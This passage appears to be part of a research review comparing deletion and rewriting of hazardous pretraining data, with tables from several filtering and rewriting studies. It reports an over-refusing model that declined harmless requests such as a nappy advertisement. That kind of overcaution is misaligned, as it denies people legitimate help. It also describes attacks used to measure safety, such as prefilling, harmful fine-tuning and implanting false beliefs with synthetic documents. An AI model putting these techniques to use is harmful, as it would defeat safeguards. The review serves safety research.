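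Larger models might also learn more from each missed document, and the two papers seem to disagree about how much this matters. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to require more accurate classifiers. Rathi and Radford found filtering more effective in larger models, even though their classifier got about 11% of its labels wrong. Both can be right, because Rathi and Radford's larger filtered models still improved at medicine, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. A large filtered model could therefore fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size and still know more than a small filtered model. That gap matters most when comparing experimental arms, but someone deciding whether to release a model cares about what the model knows. Rathi and Radford also allow that the trend could reverse in models large enough to learn from a handful of missed examples.

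### How far the results agree

In all of these experiments, a suitable filter reduced the targeted knowledge and did little damage to knowledge of distant subjects. The damage was mainly to closely related subjects, such as general chemistry for a weapons filter or medicine for a biology filter, so rewriting would have to preserve these better than deletion does to be worthwhile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and all three experiments removed broad domains.

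Results from other filtering experiments differ on how much deletion achieves, partly because the experiments measured it differently. A one-third reduction in a model's lead over random guessing, a 7,000-fold slowdown and a change in loss on Wikipedia articles have no common unit. The experiments also used different data, model sizes and classifiers.

Developers' own reports add little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the documents released with models often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much compute this took. Even a full description of the filter wouldn't show its effect without an unfiltered twin, a model that differs only in being trained on all the data. Researchers have trained such twins for medicine in *DETER* and for biological sequences in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein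 Language Models* (2026). The latter notes that nobody knows how Evo 2, a model of genomes, would have performed without its filtering.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the American developer Reflection, is typical in that it can't isolate the effect of filtering. Its biology section compares Beam with 12 models from other developers, which differ from Beam in almost every way, and there is no unfiltered Beam to compare it with. Beam scored highest on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, with 61%, against a reference score of 31% for human experts. Reflection hadn't aimed its filtering at biology, so the high score isn't evidence against filtering biology data.

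In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed data related to hacking while keeping general programming. On an internal test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0% and a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The older Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

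The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The same result can be described as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which makes the effect sound larger. The twin scored so close to 100% that the test may have been too easy to show the full effect. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that each model had three attempts at a task and received the source code and a hint, which would make up for some missing knowledge.

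The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of deleting documents from pretraining. Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, and Maier reports that the company removed security material from midtraining and reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro could have kept whatever K3 learned about hacking in the first stage of pretraining. Because Moonshot removed texts and practice tasks together, we also can't tell how much of the 9.5 points comes from missing knowledge and how much from missing practice.

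## What have the existing tests of rewriting measured?

Published tests of rewriting seem to disagree. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained with rewritten documents complied with fewer harmful requests than one trained only on safe text. Li and colleagues, using a fictional world of compounds, found that rewriting left a model easier to attack than filtering did. The two experiments rewrote different material and used different standards for a successful attack, and neither tested knowledge of real hazards. O'Brien and colleagues tested a proxy for such knowledge, but only with falsified documents.

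### Rewriting mildly harmful web pages

In a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mix that included educational web pages. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. An open language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines. The researchers also had a model turn these dialogues into short articles on ethics, which they call moral education.

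Under the scoring rules, the rewriting model would have received little dangerous technical detail. A page can score 1 for mild profanity or a mention of alcohol, and 3 for insulting a social group or briefly mentioning weapons. Detailed references to illegal activity raise the score to 4, and instructions for harmful acts raise it to 5. If the classifiers correctly identified the quellite page as a dangerous recipe, it would be turned into a refusal dialogue, which keeps the topic and drops most of the facts. If they wrongly classified it as ordinary chemistry, it would score 0 and stay in the training data unchanged, so the page would be rewritten only if its score fell between those two cases.

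Maini and colleagues prompted a model to rewrite documents as podcasts, textbook chapters, talks and conversations, nearly all for middle-school pupils. They told it to keep the core ideas, explain why sensitive ones are sensitive and make every sentence safe on its own. Early prompts produced text that skipped important details, so they revised the prompts until the rewrites kept more of the facts. They were therefore trying to reframe the information rather than remove it. But a chemistry paper retold for 12-year-olds would probably lose most of its temperatures and reagents, even with an instruction to keep the core ideas, so in practice the method might strip technical documents of their detail.

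The researchers checked the rewrites by counting phrases such as "credit card fraud" and "bomb attack", which appeared much less often than in the original web pages. This count shows that the language changed, but it wouldn't show whether a rewritten page still gave the figure of 61 degrees.

After pretraining, Maini and colleagues trained all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The models then refused almost every harmful request, which made them hard to tell apart. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured attack success again.

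Each row of the table after the second adds something to the row above it. The general average covers nine tests, including MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Maini and colleagues give no general scores for the model with refusal dialogues but no moral education.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning | General average | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
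| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus rewrites of documents scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | | | |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

Adding the rewrites lowered attack success by 10.2 points compared with training only on documents that scored 0, and by 5.2 points compared with training on everything. The paper's best-known result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from combining all the additions in the table with a tag that marks unsafe passages during training. Most of that fall therefore came from something other than rewriting.

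Because the additions are cumulative, the table doesn't show how well each would work alone. The refusal dialogues were tested only together with the rewrites, and they might have worked just as well without them. The paper also doesn't report how many tokens of each kind of text each model trained on. Many of the rewrites are scripts and conversations, and training on more conversation may change how a model responds to requests, whatever the conversations are about. Replacing the flagged pages with harmless conversations would help to rule this out.

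The model trained only on documents scoring 0 is also a poor stand-in for the kind of deletion O'Brien and colleagues tested. Its training data excluded pages with mild swearing or unqualified financial advice as well as dangerous ones. Its attack success rate was 5 points higher than that of the model trained on everything, which suggests that removing nearly all unpleasant text can make a model's refusals easier to break. Removing only papers about pathogens might not have this effect.

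### Why these scores say little about knowledge

Fine-tuning on school maths teaches a model nothing about weapons. If a model complies with more requests afterwards, this is probably because its refusals have weakened. The five models could have produced the attack success rates in the table even if they all knew the same hazardous facts.

The scoring has the same limitation. Maini and colleagues used a judge model that rejects vague or very short answers but isn't instructed to check whether the information is correct, so an invented quellite recipe could count as a success.

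The models may also have been too weak for a test of hazardous knowledge to work. They scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 45% on MMLU but only 36% on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio. These weaker models would probably have scored close to chance whatever their training data.

The general scores also provide little evidence that rewriting preserves useful facts. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe text could significantly reduce factual coverage, but their model trained that way had almost the same average score as the model trained on everything. Adding the rewrites then lowered the TriviaQA score by 1.6 points. However, these tests cover general subjects and could easily miss facts that appear only in flagged pages.

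Later tests of SafeLM, the finished model from this project, make even the result on propensity less clear. Li and colleagues used prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. SafeLM complied with 60.9% of harmful requests, compared with 64.2% for a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining and safety training. SafeLM had trained on about six times as much text, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the method gives little protection against prefilling.

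SafeLM also refuses many harmless requests. In one example from Li and colleagues, it declined to write an advertisement for nappies. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, report that it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, while their own models of the same size refused 13.6% to 17.2%. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, it refused 17.3%, but attacks on it succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from its post-training and from a general readiness to refuse. Maini and colleagues had not found this over-refusal in their own test of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

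### An invented world of drugs

Li and colleagues avoided some of these problems by inventing the facts. Their synthetic environment, MedSafetyWorld, has 10,000 compounds, such as "carvoraidon", and 1,500 health outcomes, some of which they labelled unsafe. It contains 20,000 links from a single compound to an outcome and 6,000 from a pair of compounds to an outcome. A program turned each link into 1,400 differently worded statements, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had read.

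A statement can go from cause to effect (forward) or from effect to cause (reverse). If quellite were part of this world, "quellite causes fainting" would be a forward statement and "fainting can be caused by quellite" would be a reverse one. Li and colleagues count only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes as harmful, because someone who wants to cause an effect could learn from them what to use. They allow forward statements about such outcomes because patients ask about side effects.

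The researchers pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens for each treatment of the harmful statements, then taught it to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones. They attacked the models by prefilling the answer with the better of two openings and by fine-tuning on harmless examples. An attack succeeded only if the model named a correct compound. This makes the measure much closer to a test of knowledge than the one in *Safety Pretraining*, although an attack still counts as a failure if the model knows the answer but refuses to give it.

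| Treatment | Training text about unsafe outcomes | Success with prefilling | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Forward statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewriting | Forward statements and rewritten reverse statements | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Wider filtering | None | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Filtering plus safety reflections | Forward statements, with safety labels | 7.6% | 2.2% |

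The test appears to have used 500 harmful questions, which would give the difference between two models a standard error of about 3 points. Rewriting did worse than filtering by 12.4 points under prefilling and 18.8 points after fine-tuning, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gaps. However, each treatment had only one model, and repeating the training might give different gaps.

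### How the filtered model knew the answers

The filter removed "fainting can be caused by quellite" but left "quellite causes fainting" in the training data. The data also included many reverse statements about safe outcomes, which taught the model to go from an effect to a cause. It could then reverse the statement about quellite when asked what causes fainting. The corpus also included sentences that mention a compound and its outcome together without stating how they are connected. These may have made the reversal easier, but Li and colleagues didn't test their effect separately.

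Li and colleagues describe this as unsafe behaviour that the model generalised from safe data. One could equally say that the filter left the dangerous fact in place, since the forward statement contains everything an attacker needs. Real filters can make the same mistake, for instance by deleting a page on how to poison someone but keeping a safety sheet that names the poison. A recipe is harder to recover in this way, because knowing that quellite causes fainting doesn't help a model work out that the mixture should stay at 61 degrees for nine hours.

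The wider filter removed every statement about an unsafe outcome and brought the success of both attacks close to zero. But general accuracy fell from 73.46% to 53.89%, and Li and colleagues conclude that too little data remained for the model to answer safe questions well.

There is a simpler explanation for most of that fall. The general test includes forward questions about unsafe outcomes, such as what quellite does to people, and the wider filter had removed the answers. If such questions made up a third of the test, and the model had been equally good at every kind of question, losing all of them would lower the score to

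73.46% × 2/3 ≈ 49%

The observed score was a little higher than this, so the fall may come entirely from losing the facts that the filter was meant to delete. Losing them does matter to a patient who asks about side effects, but the result isn't good evidence that deletion harms knowledge of other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found little such harm in much larger models.

### Why rewriting did worse than filtering

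Li and colleagues rewrote each harmful statement with a template that describes the unsafe outcome as dangerous. The paper doesn't include the template, but the rewritten statements probably still name the compound. A sentence such as "making people faint with quellite is dangerous" warns against the act but also links the effect to the compound, in exactly the direction needed to answer the attacker's question. The filtered model had to infer that answer. If so, MedSafetyWorld tested reframing, and the model kept the fact, as the table of predictions for quellite would suggest.

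The paper also doesn't mention matching the amount of training text between treatments. If the filtered statements weren't replaced, the rewrite model was trained on more text than the filtered model, with more mentions of each dangerous compound. Some of its advantage could come from this repetition. Training a filtered model on extra forward statements would help measure how much.

Post-training can shift the scores by a similar amount. Li and colleagues' method, shown in the last row of the table, adds a short judgement of "safe" or "unsafe" after each stretch of training text. In one variant, they added these judgements only during post-training, apparently to a model pretrained on the same filtered data. That model gave correct harmful answers 44.2% of the time under prefilling, compared with 30.6% for the ordinary filtered model. The gap is slightly larger than the one between filtering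 and rewriting, and it can't be due to what the models read about drugs during pretraining.

The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the training examples as safe reverse questions in one passage and as forward questions about pairs of compounds in another. If the examples were reverse questions, they would have trained the model to reason from effects to causes, which is the skill the attack requires. The higher success rates after fine-tuning might then partly reflect improvement in that skill, as well as weaker refusals.

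The safety reflections also show that a low attack success rate can be a misleading measure of knowledge. The model trained with them was trained on the same statements about drugs as the filtered model and scored 75% on the general test, so it had presumably learned the same dangerous links. Yet the attacks succeeded only 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, more likely because the model had learned to stop before answering than because it had forgotten nearly everything harmful.

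### False biology added to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested falsified documents made from real scientific text and measured the model's knowledge. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a weakly and a strongly falsified version of the WMDP papers they had used to build their filters. In their example of weak falsification, a bacterium becomes "cone-shaped" and grows in square orange colonies. They mixed each version into the annealing data of a model whose training data had already been through the strong filter.

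The researchers tested whether false beliefs would protect a model better than ignorance. An attacker who fine-tunes an ignorant model only has to supply the missing facts, but a model with false beliefs might also have to unlearn them. The control was therefore the strong-filter model without any falsified papers. This is fairly close to comparing deletion with rewriting, but the rewrites came from a separate collection of papers instead of the flagged set, and appeared only in annealing.

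The falsified papers seemed to slow the models' learning of the real facts slightly during fine-tuning, but only on multiple-choice questions. They brought no improvement on the other tests and often raised the proxy-knowledge score. The strong-filter model had scored 35% on the robust multiple-choice questions and 24% on the cloze test, so the falsehoods had apparently made a model that knew fairly little look better informed.

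O'Brien and colleagues found this surprising, since false information shouldn't teach correct facts. They suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biology vocabulary, which helped the models use clues in the answer options. If two terms often appear together in the training data, a model may choose the answer that combines them, even if every claim about them in the data is false.

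O'Brien and colleagues also think the rewriting was too inconsistent to create firm beliefs. Claude rewrote each passage separately, with no shared list of false facts. One page might say that quellite forms at 84 degrees, another 70 and another 95. A model trained on all three would learn that the recipe involves heating, but nothing in the text would favor one wrong temperature over the others. An earlier Anthropic experiment changed models' beliefs with synthetic documents, but they conclude that doing this at scale may need much more carefully designed text.

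Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test either. Some true information may also have survived, because Claude was prompted to leave common knowledge unchanged and alter only college-level material in the weaker version. Training another model on the same amount of harmless biology would show how much of the increase comes from vocabulary. Testing the models on the false facts would show whether they had learned any.

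The result matters for other kinds of rewriting because reframed and stripped papers also contain plenty of biological vocabulary. A model trained on them might score higher on WMDP-Bio than one trained without the flagged papers, even if the rewrites taught it no hazardous facts. An experiment that used only this test could therefore make rewriting look more dangerous than it is.

### Does exposure to bad data help?

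Maini and colleagues draw a broad lesson from the poor result of training only on documents that scored 0. They argue that a model which has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it, and that "Safety is not about censorship." O'Brien and colleagues report that *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by another group, found something similar with toxic text and offered a similar explanation. If that explanation applied to all harmful content, deleting hazardous science would be a mistake.

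O'Brien and colleagues doubt that exposure to bad data helps with dangerous knowledge, because their filtered models both had less of it and were harder to retrain. They propose that such exposure can help with propensities, like rudeness or a willingness to attempt harmful tasks, but that deletion still works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents.

To test the part about propensities, O'Brien and colleagues took two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They attacked both models by putting examples of compliance in the prompt, adding a machine-optimised string, disturbing their internal activity, and fine-tuning them on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave the models 250 new harmful requests, and GPT-4o graded the responses.

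The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered model, and substantially more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Both models resisted the optimised string and the internal disturbance fairly well. The researchers also tried applying falsification to behaviour, by training the models on answers that comply but give incorrect instructions. This was largely ineffective, but circuit breaking, which they had also applied to their own unfiltered model, worked.

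These results fit the hypothesis, but they support it less than they seem to. They come from the same small models whose behaviour prompted the hypothesis, and O'Brien and colleagues caution against applying the results to large models. The tests measured compliance and general ability, so they don't show how filtering affected the models' hazardous knowledge. The kinds of attack were the same as in *Deep Ignorance*, but the subject, filter and model size differed, and any of these could explain why filtering worked better there.

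Minder and colleagues provide more direct evidence that exposure can improve behaviour. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, including every document that Maini and colleagues' classifier scored 3 or higher. Each comment judges the preceding text against a written set of principles. In one variant, the model still read the harmful documents but was trained to predict only the comments in them. It followed the principles only about as well as a model trained without comments, and it resisted attacks less well than the model trained on both the comments and the documents. Learning to predict the harmful text seems to have helped the model learn from the comments on it.

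In contrast, Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made it easier to teach their model to refuse health questions. A model therefore doesn't always need to know a subject to refuse questions about it.

If reframed text makes models more inclined to refuse but also preserves the facts, that could also explain why the two comparisons of filtering and rewriting disagree. Maini and colleagues, who gave models credit for declining and didn't check whether compliant answers were right, found that rewriting worked better. Li and colleagues required a correct answer and found that filtering worked better. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues' rewriting also didn't make their model better at refusing under attack.

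## What can a rewritten document still teach?

The existing comparisons of filtering and rewriting disagree, so the best guide to what a rewritten page teaches is general research on how models learn facts. Little of this research concerns safety. Some of it comes from people who rewrite documents to make a model remember more of them, which is a bad sign for using rewriting to make a model learn less.

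### Why a warning can teach the recipe

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, give a formula that amounts to

loss = −Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, and the sum covers every token in the training text. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a sentence recommends an act or condemns it.

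The original quellite page includes the instruction "hold the mixture at 61 degrees for nine hours". Suppose the model gives "61" a probability of 1% after the word "at". That token then adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only about 0.7. The same arithmetic applies to the reframed page, which describes people who "hold the solution at 61 degrees for nine hours". Training also rewards the model for predicting "This is dangerous and wrong", so it can learn the warning along with the temperature.

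A model predicts each token only from the text before it, so a warning at the end of the page comes too late to affect the prediction of "61". But the reframed page also opens with a teacher explaining why nobody should make quellite, so the model learns to predict that temperature in that kind of lesson and might not give the same answer to a plain question. The formula can't show how far the knowledge carries over, so this needs experiments.

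Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked step by step how a model learns facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages of invented facts, including one about the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training of OLMo, an open model, at sizes of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each time the 7-billion-parameter model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the fact's key words jumped, then partly fell as training continued on other text. The gains accumulated over ten exposures spaced 100 training steps apart. The probability also rose in test sentences that worded the fact differently, so the model was learning more than the passage's exact wording.

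Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact if its exposures to that fact are too far apart, because each gain fades before the next exposure. Deleting pages about quellite would work partly by widening the gaps between exposures. Reframing the pages but keeping the figure of 61 degrees would leave those gaps unchanged.

### Does new wording make facts easier to learn?

Chang and colleagues compared training a model on ten identical copies of a passage with training it on ten paraphrases. The copies produced bigger jumps in the probability the model assigned to the facts, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the test, both sets had raised the probability by a similar amount, so the model had learned about as much from reworded facts as from repeated ones.

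In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found a much larger benefit from rewording. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They pretrained small models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
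|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different wordings | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person could recite the biographies almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal activity. For this model, the classifiers could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it. The model seemed to have learned the employer as the text that follows a particular birth date, university and so on. When a model was trained on five wordings of each biography, with the order shuffled, the classifiers could identify nearly every detail as soon as the person's name had appeared.

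Rewriting might make a hazardous fact easier for a model to learn if the fact originally appears in only one wording. Suppose three websites host identical copies of the quellite page. If a developer rewrites each copy separately, a model trained on the results gets three wordings instead of one, and it might answer questions about quellite better than a model trained on the originals.

However, real models probably depend less on rewording than the score of 9.7% suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, a model trained on one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Web text contains many questions and answers, so an ordinary corpus may already teach models to retrieve facts that appear in only one wording.

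Lee and colleagues tested both ideas on more complicated material. They continued training OLMo-2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. When they repeated an original document, the 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse. Mixing in nine paraphrases prevented this sharp decline, and the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model.

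The benefit of paraphrasing also depended on batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each weight update. Larger batches dilute the repeated document with more ordinary text, which prevents the same collapse, so paraphrasing adds less. Lee and colleagues think this explains why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, found a large benefit, while Chang and colleagues, who used very large ones, did not. Developers pretrain large models with large batches, so paraphrasing alone probably wouldn't make hazardous facts much easier to learn.

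### Textbooks, blogs and questions

Reframing usually changes more than a document's wording. It might turn a paper into a lesson or a conversation, and Lee and colleagues found that such changes help models learn. They had a language model turn each document into textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages. In the test closest to real pretraining, they resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model from a saved checkpoint, with its original data and a batch size of 1,024. They inserted the same number of tokens about the documents in every condition.

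| Text inserted into training | Multiple-choice accuracy | Log-probability of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 37.2% | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5% | −10.33 |
| Textbook, blog and question-and-answer versions only | 42.3% | −11.99 |

A log-probability closer to zero means that the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The last row is the closest this research comes to a reframing arm, because the rewrites completely replaced the originals. Measured by exact answers, the rewrites produced 68% of the originals' improvement (4.31 ÷ 6.30). On multiple choice, they produced nearly three times as much improvement as the originals.

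Those scores are surprising, because only 33% of the answers appeared word for word in the rewrites, compared with 70% in the originals. The model may have learned many of the facts from other phrasing. If so, searching for exact phrases would be a poor way to audit a rewritten dataset. Or the rewrites may have given the model a better general grasp of each subject, helping it rule out wrong options. O'Brien and colleagues offered a similar explanation when falsified biology papers raised their model's scores.

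Lee and colleagues tried 11 set-ups with different models or settings and found no clear link between a rewriting model's knowledge of the subject and the score of the model trained on its rewrites. A small, cheap model could therefore pass on hazardous details that it couldn't have supplied itself.

Turning a document into separate facts may teach a model even more. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues invented 23 companies and trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about them. The model answered 4.2% of questions correctly after training on the raw text and 17.7% after training on 100 rephrasings of each document. When the researchers extracted each fact, named the company in it and presented it as an answer to a request, the model answered 81.8% correctly. The methods generated different amounts of text, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a rewrite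 in which a pupil asks for the temperature and a teacher gives it is closer to the extracted facts than to a paraphrase.

Commercial developers also use rewriting to teach facts. *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025) explains that Moonshot rephrased text for its model Kimi K2 so that the same fact would appear in several styles. According to *kimi K2*, a set of online notes, the model scored 28.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, with ten rephrasings of the text and 23.8% with the text repeated unchanged.

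These rewrites were written to teach, and none contained warnings. Lee and colleagues also inserted text about each document 100 times in 100 training steps, far more often than a hazardous paper would normally appear. The results show what reformatting can do under favourable conditions, so a safety rewrite might teach less.

### Do disclaimers stop a model from learning?

The closest evidence on warnings comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts. They usually fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated one falsehood as true, such as the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in its answers and defended it when challenged.

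In one variant, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which claims were false. These disclaimers weakened belief in egregious falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could recognise that the documents were untrustworthy when asked, but they still absorbed the claims.

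A safety warning should interfere with learning even less than these disclaimers did. "Nobody should make quellite" doesn't cast doubt on the temperature, and a model has no prior knowledge that would make 61 degrees seem implausible. The result supports the prediction that models learn the facts in reframed documents.

An instruction to pretend the false claims were true did block learning when Slocum and colleagues put it at the start of training chats. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the beliefs. They think training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of a document, with no chat, weakened belief but didn't prevent it.

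A model can sometimes confine what it learns to the setting where it learned it. Training on a chat in which an assistant discusses quellite only as a safety trainer might have this effect. The model would then omit the temperature when answering plain questions but could give it if asked to play the trainer, so plain questions alone would make the rewrite look safer than it is.

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished assistant, which already had a usual way of answering and could keep pretending separate from it. A model in early pretraining has no usual way of answering. It would also see most hazardous facts only a few times, whereas Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of text on each falsehood. If those few exposures all came inside warnings, the fact might end up more closely tied to the warning, but nobody seems to have tested this.

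### What a rewriting model leaves out

All of this assumes that the facts survive the rewrite. A rewriting model might drop numbers, names and steps without being told to. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that read professional documents, gives an example from a company's annual filing. Paraphrasing turned a sentence containing figures into a statement that a division "saw substantial revenue growth in 2023". If this happened to the quellite page, "61 degrees for nine hours" might become "gentle heat for most of a day", and reframing would have the same effect as stripping.

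How often this happens depends on the instructions and the text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares 91,953 AI rewrites of abstracts with the originals. For each of the 23 model versions tested, at least half of the rewrites kept every number. Abstracts are short, though, and a model rewriting a long laboratory protocol has many more chances to leave something out.

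Rewriting keeps most of the facts in a document when the developer asks to keep them. Ovadia and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions about companies they had invented. It answered 98.4% correctly when given the full documents and 95.5% when given only the facts that a smaller model had extracted from them. On a set of obscure Wikipedia articles, the score fell from 99.0% to 97.1%. Rewrites that simplify the text, like Maini and colleagues' versions for middle-school pupils, probably lose more facts.

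Accidental loss is also a weak defence when many pages contain the same recipe. The quellite recipe has five details that matter: the salt, the solvent, the temperature, the time and the moment to add the ash. Suppose each detail independently has an even chance of surviving each rewrite. The chance that a single rewrite keeps all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if ten pages give the recipe, the chance that every detail survives somewhere is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵, or more than 99%. Each detail would appear about five times instead of ten, which may or may not be enough for the model to learn it. Losses would protect better if the rewriting model consistently dropped the same kind of detail, such as temperatures.

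A developer who wants particular details removed should therefore name them. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) tests this for privacy, where the aim is to stop people from finding the original of an anonymised document by searching for phrases from it. Asking a small model to rewrite the whole text removed only 40–50% of the exact phrase matches. Giving it a list of phrases to change removed nearly all of them, usually with little effect on the overall meaning. Changing a phrase isn't the same as removing a fact, but the result suggests that stripping needs a list of hazardous details for each document, which a person or model would have to compile.

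### Rival predictions

The evidence supports two competing predictions for each kind of rewriting. In the table, the "deletion model" was trained without the flagged documents, and the "unfiltered model" was trained on the originals.

| Rewriting | Prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Knowledge close to the unfiltered model's, and perhaps greater if the rewrites vary the wording and format | Knowledge close to the deletion model's, because the rewrites lost the details or the model tied them to the warnings |
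| Stripping | Knowledge equal to the deletion model's | Higher scores than the deletion model's, because details slipped through or familiar vocabulary helped with guessing |
| Falsifying | Confident wrong answers that match the planted falsehoods | Scores at or above the deletion model's, because the model learned the vocabulary but no firm falsehoods |

For reframing, the first prediction looks more likely whenever the rewrites keep the numbers and steps. On the cloze test in *Deep Ignorance*, the strong-filter model scored 24% and the unfiltered model 36%. As a rough estimate, if reframed papers taught 68% as much as the originals, as the rewrites did on Lee and colleagues' exact-answer measure, a model trained on them would score about 32%. On a multiple-choice test, it might beat the unfiltered model.

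The gap between reframing and deletion should also grow with model size. Lee and colleagues found that changing the format gave the 1-billion-parameter model little advantage, but the benefit appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with size. A pilot with a small model could therefore wrongly suggest that reframing is safe.

How much a model learns from stripped documents should depend more on the hazardous detail left in them than on their tone. If two sets of stripped documents contain equally little detail but only one has stern warnings, models trained on each set should know equally little about how to make quellite.

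Falsifying documents should work only if the falsehoods agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues found that making their documents more consistent substantially strengthened the false beliefs. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that their falsified papers failed partly because the papers contradicted each other. Even with consistent documents, implanting one plausible falsehood typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and a developer would need to implant thousands of such falsehoods to cover a field of biology.

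Falsifying documents might also change how a model behaves. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on claims that contradict what it already knows can make it misaligned, even when the claims are realistic. A model trained on falsified papers from the start of pretraining may have no true belief for them to contradict. The risk seems greater if the developer adds them during annealing, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because the model has already learned a lot of real biology by then.

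## Which models must be trained for a fair comparison?

Testing these predictions takes at least six models, all trained on the same corpus except for whatever replaces the flagged documents. With fewer models, a gap between two scores could have several causes, which was a problem with Maini and colleagues' cumulative design.

### Six arms

The researchers run the filter once, so every arm starts from the same set of flagged documents. The scores in this table are invented, and each represents the share of questions about those documents that a model answers correctly.

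| Arm | Text in place of the flagged documents | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The original documents | 60% |
| Delete | Harmless documents from the same field | 30% |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites with the same facts and a neutral tone | 57% |
| Reframe | Rewrites with the same facts, plus warnings and context | 50% |
| Strip | Rewrites on the same topic without the technical facts | 35% |
| Synthetic control | Harmless documents from the same field, rewritten by the same model | 34% |

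The keep and delete arms mark the two ends of the scale. In the delete arm, the replacement text has to come from the same field as the deleted documents. If the researchers swapped chemistry pages for film reviews, the model would be trained on less chemistry overall, and it might fail a question about quellite because it had learned too little about solvents. Documents that a blocklist flags but a classifier then approves are a convenient source of replacements, and O'Brien and colleagues used them in their annealing data.

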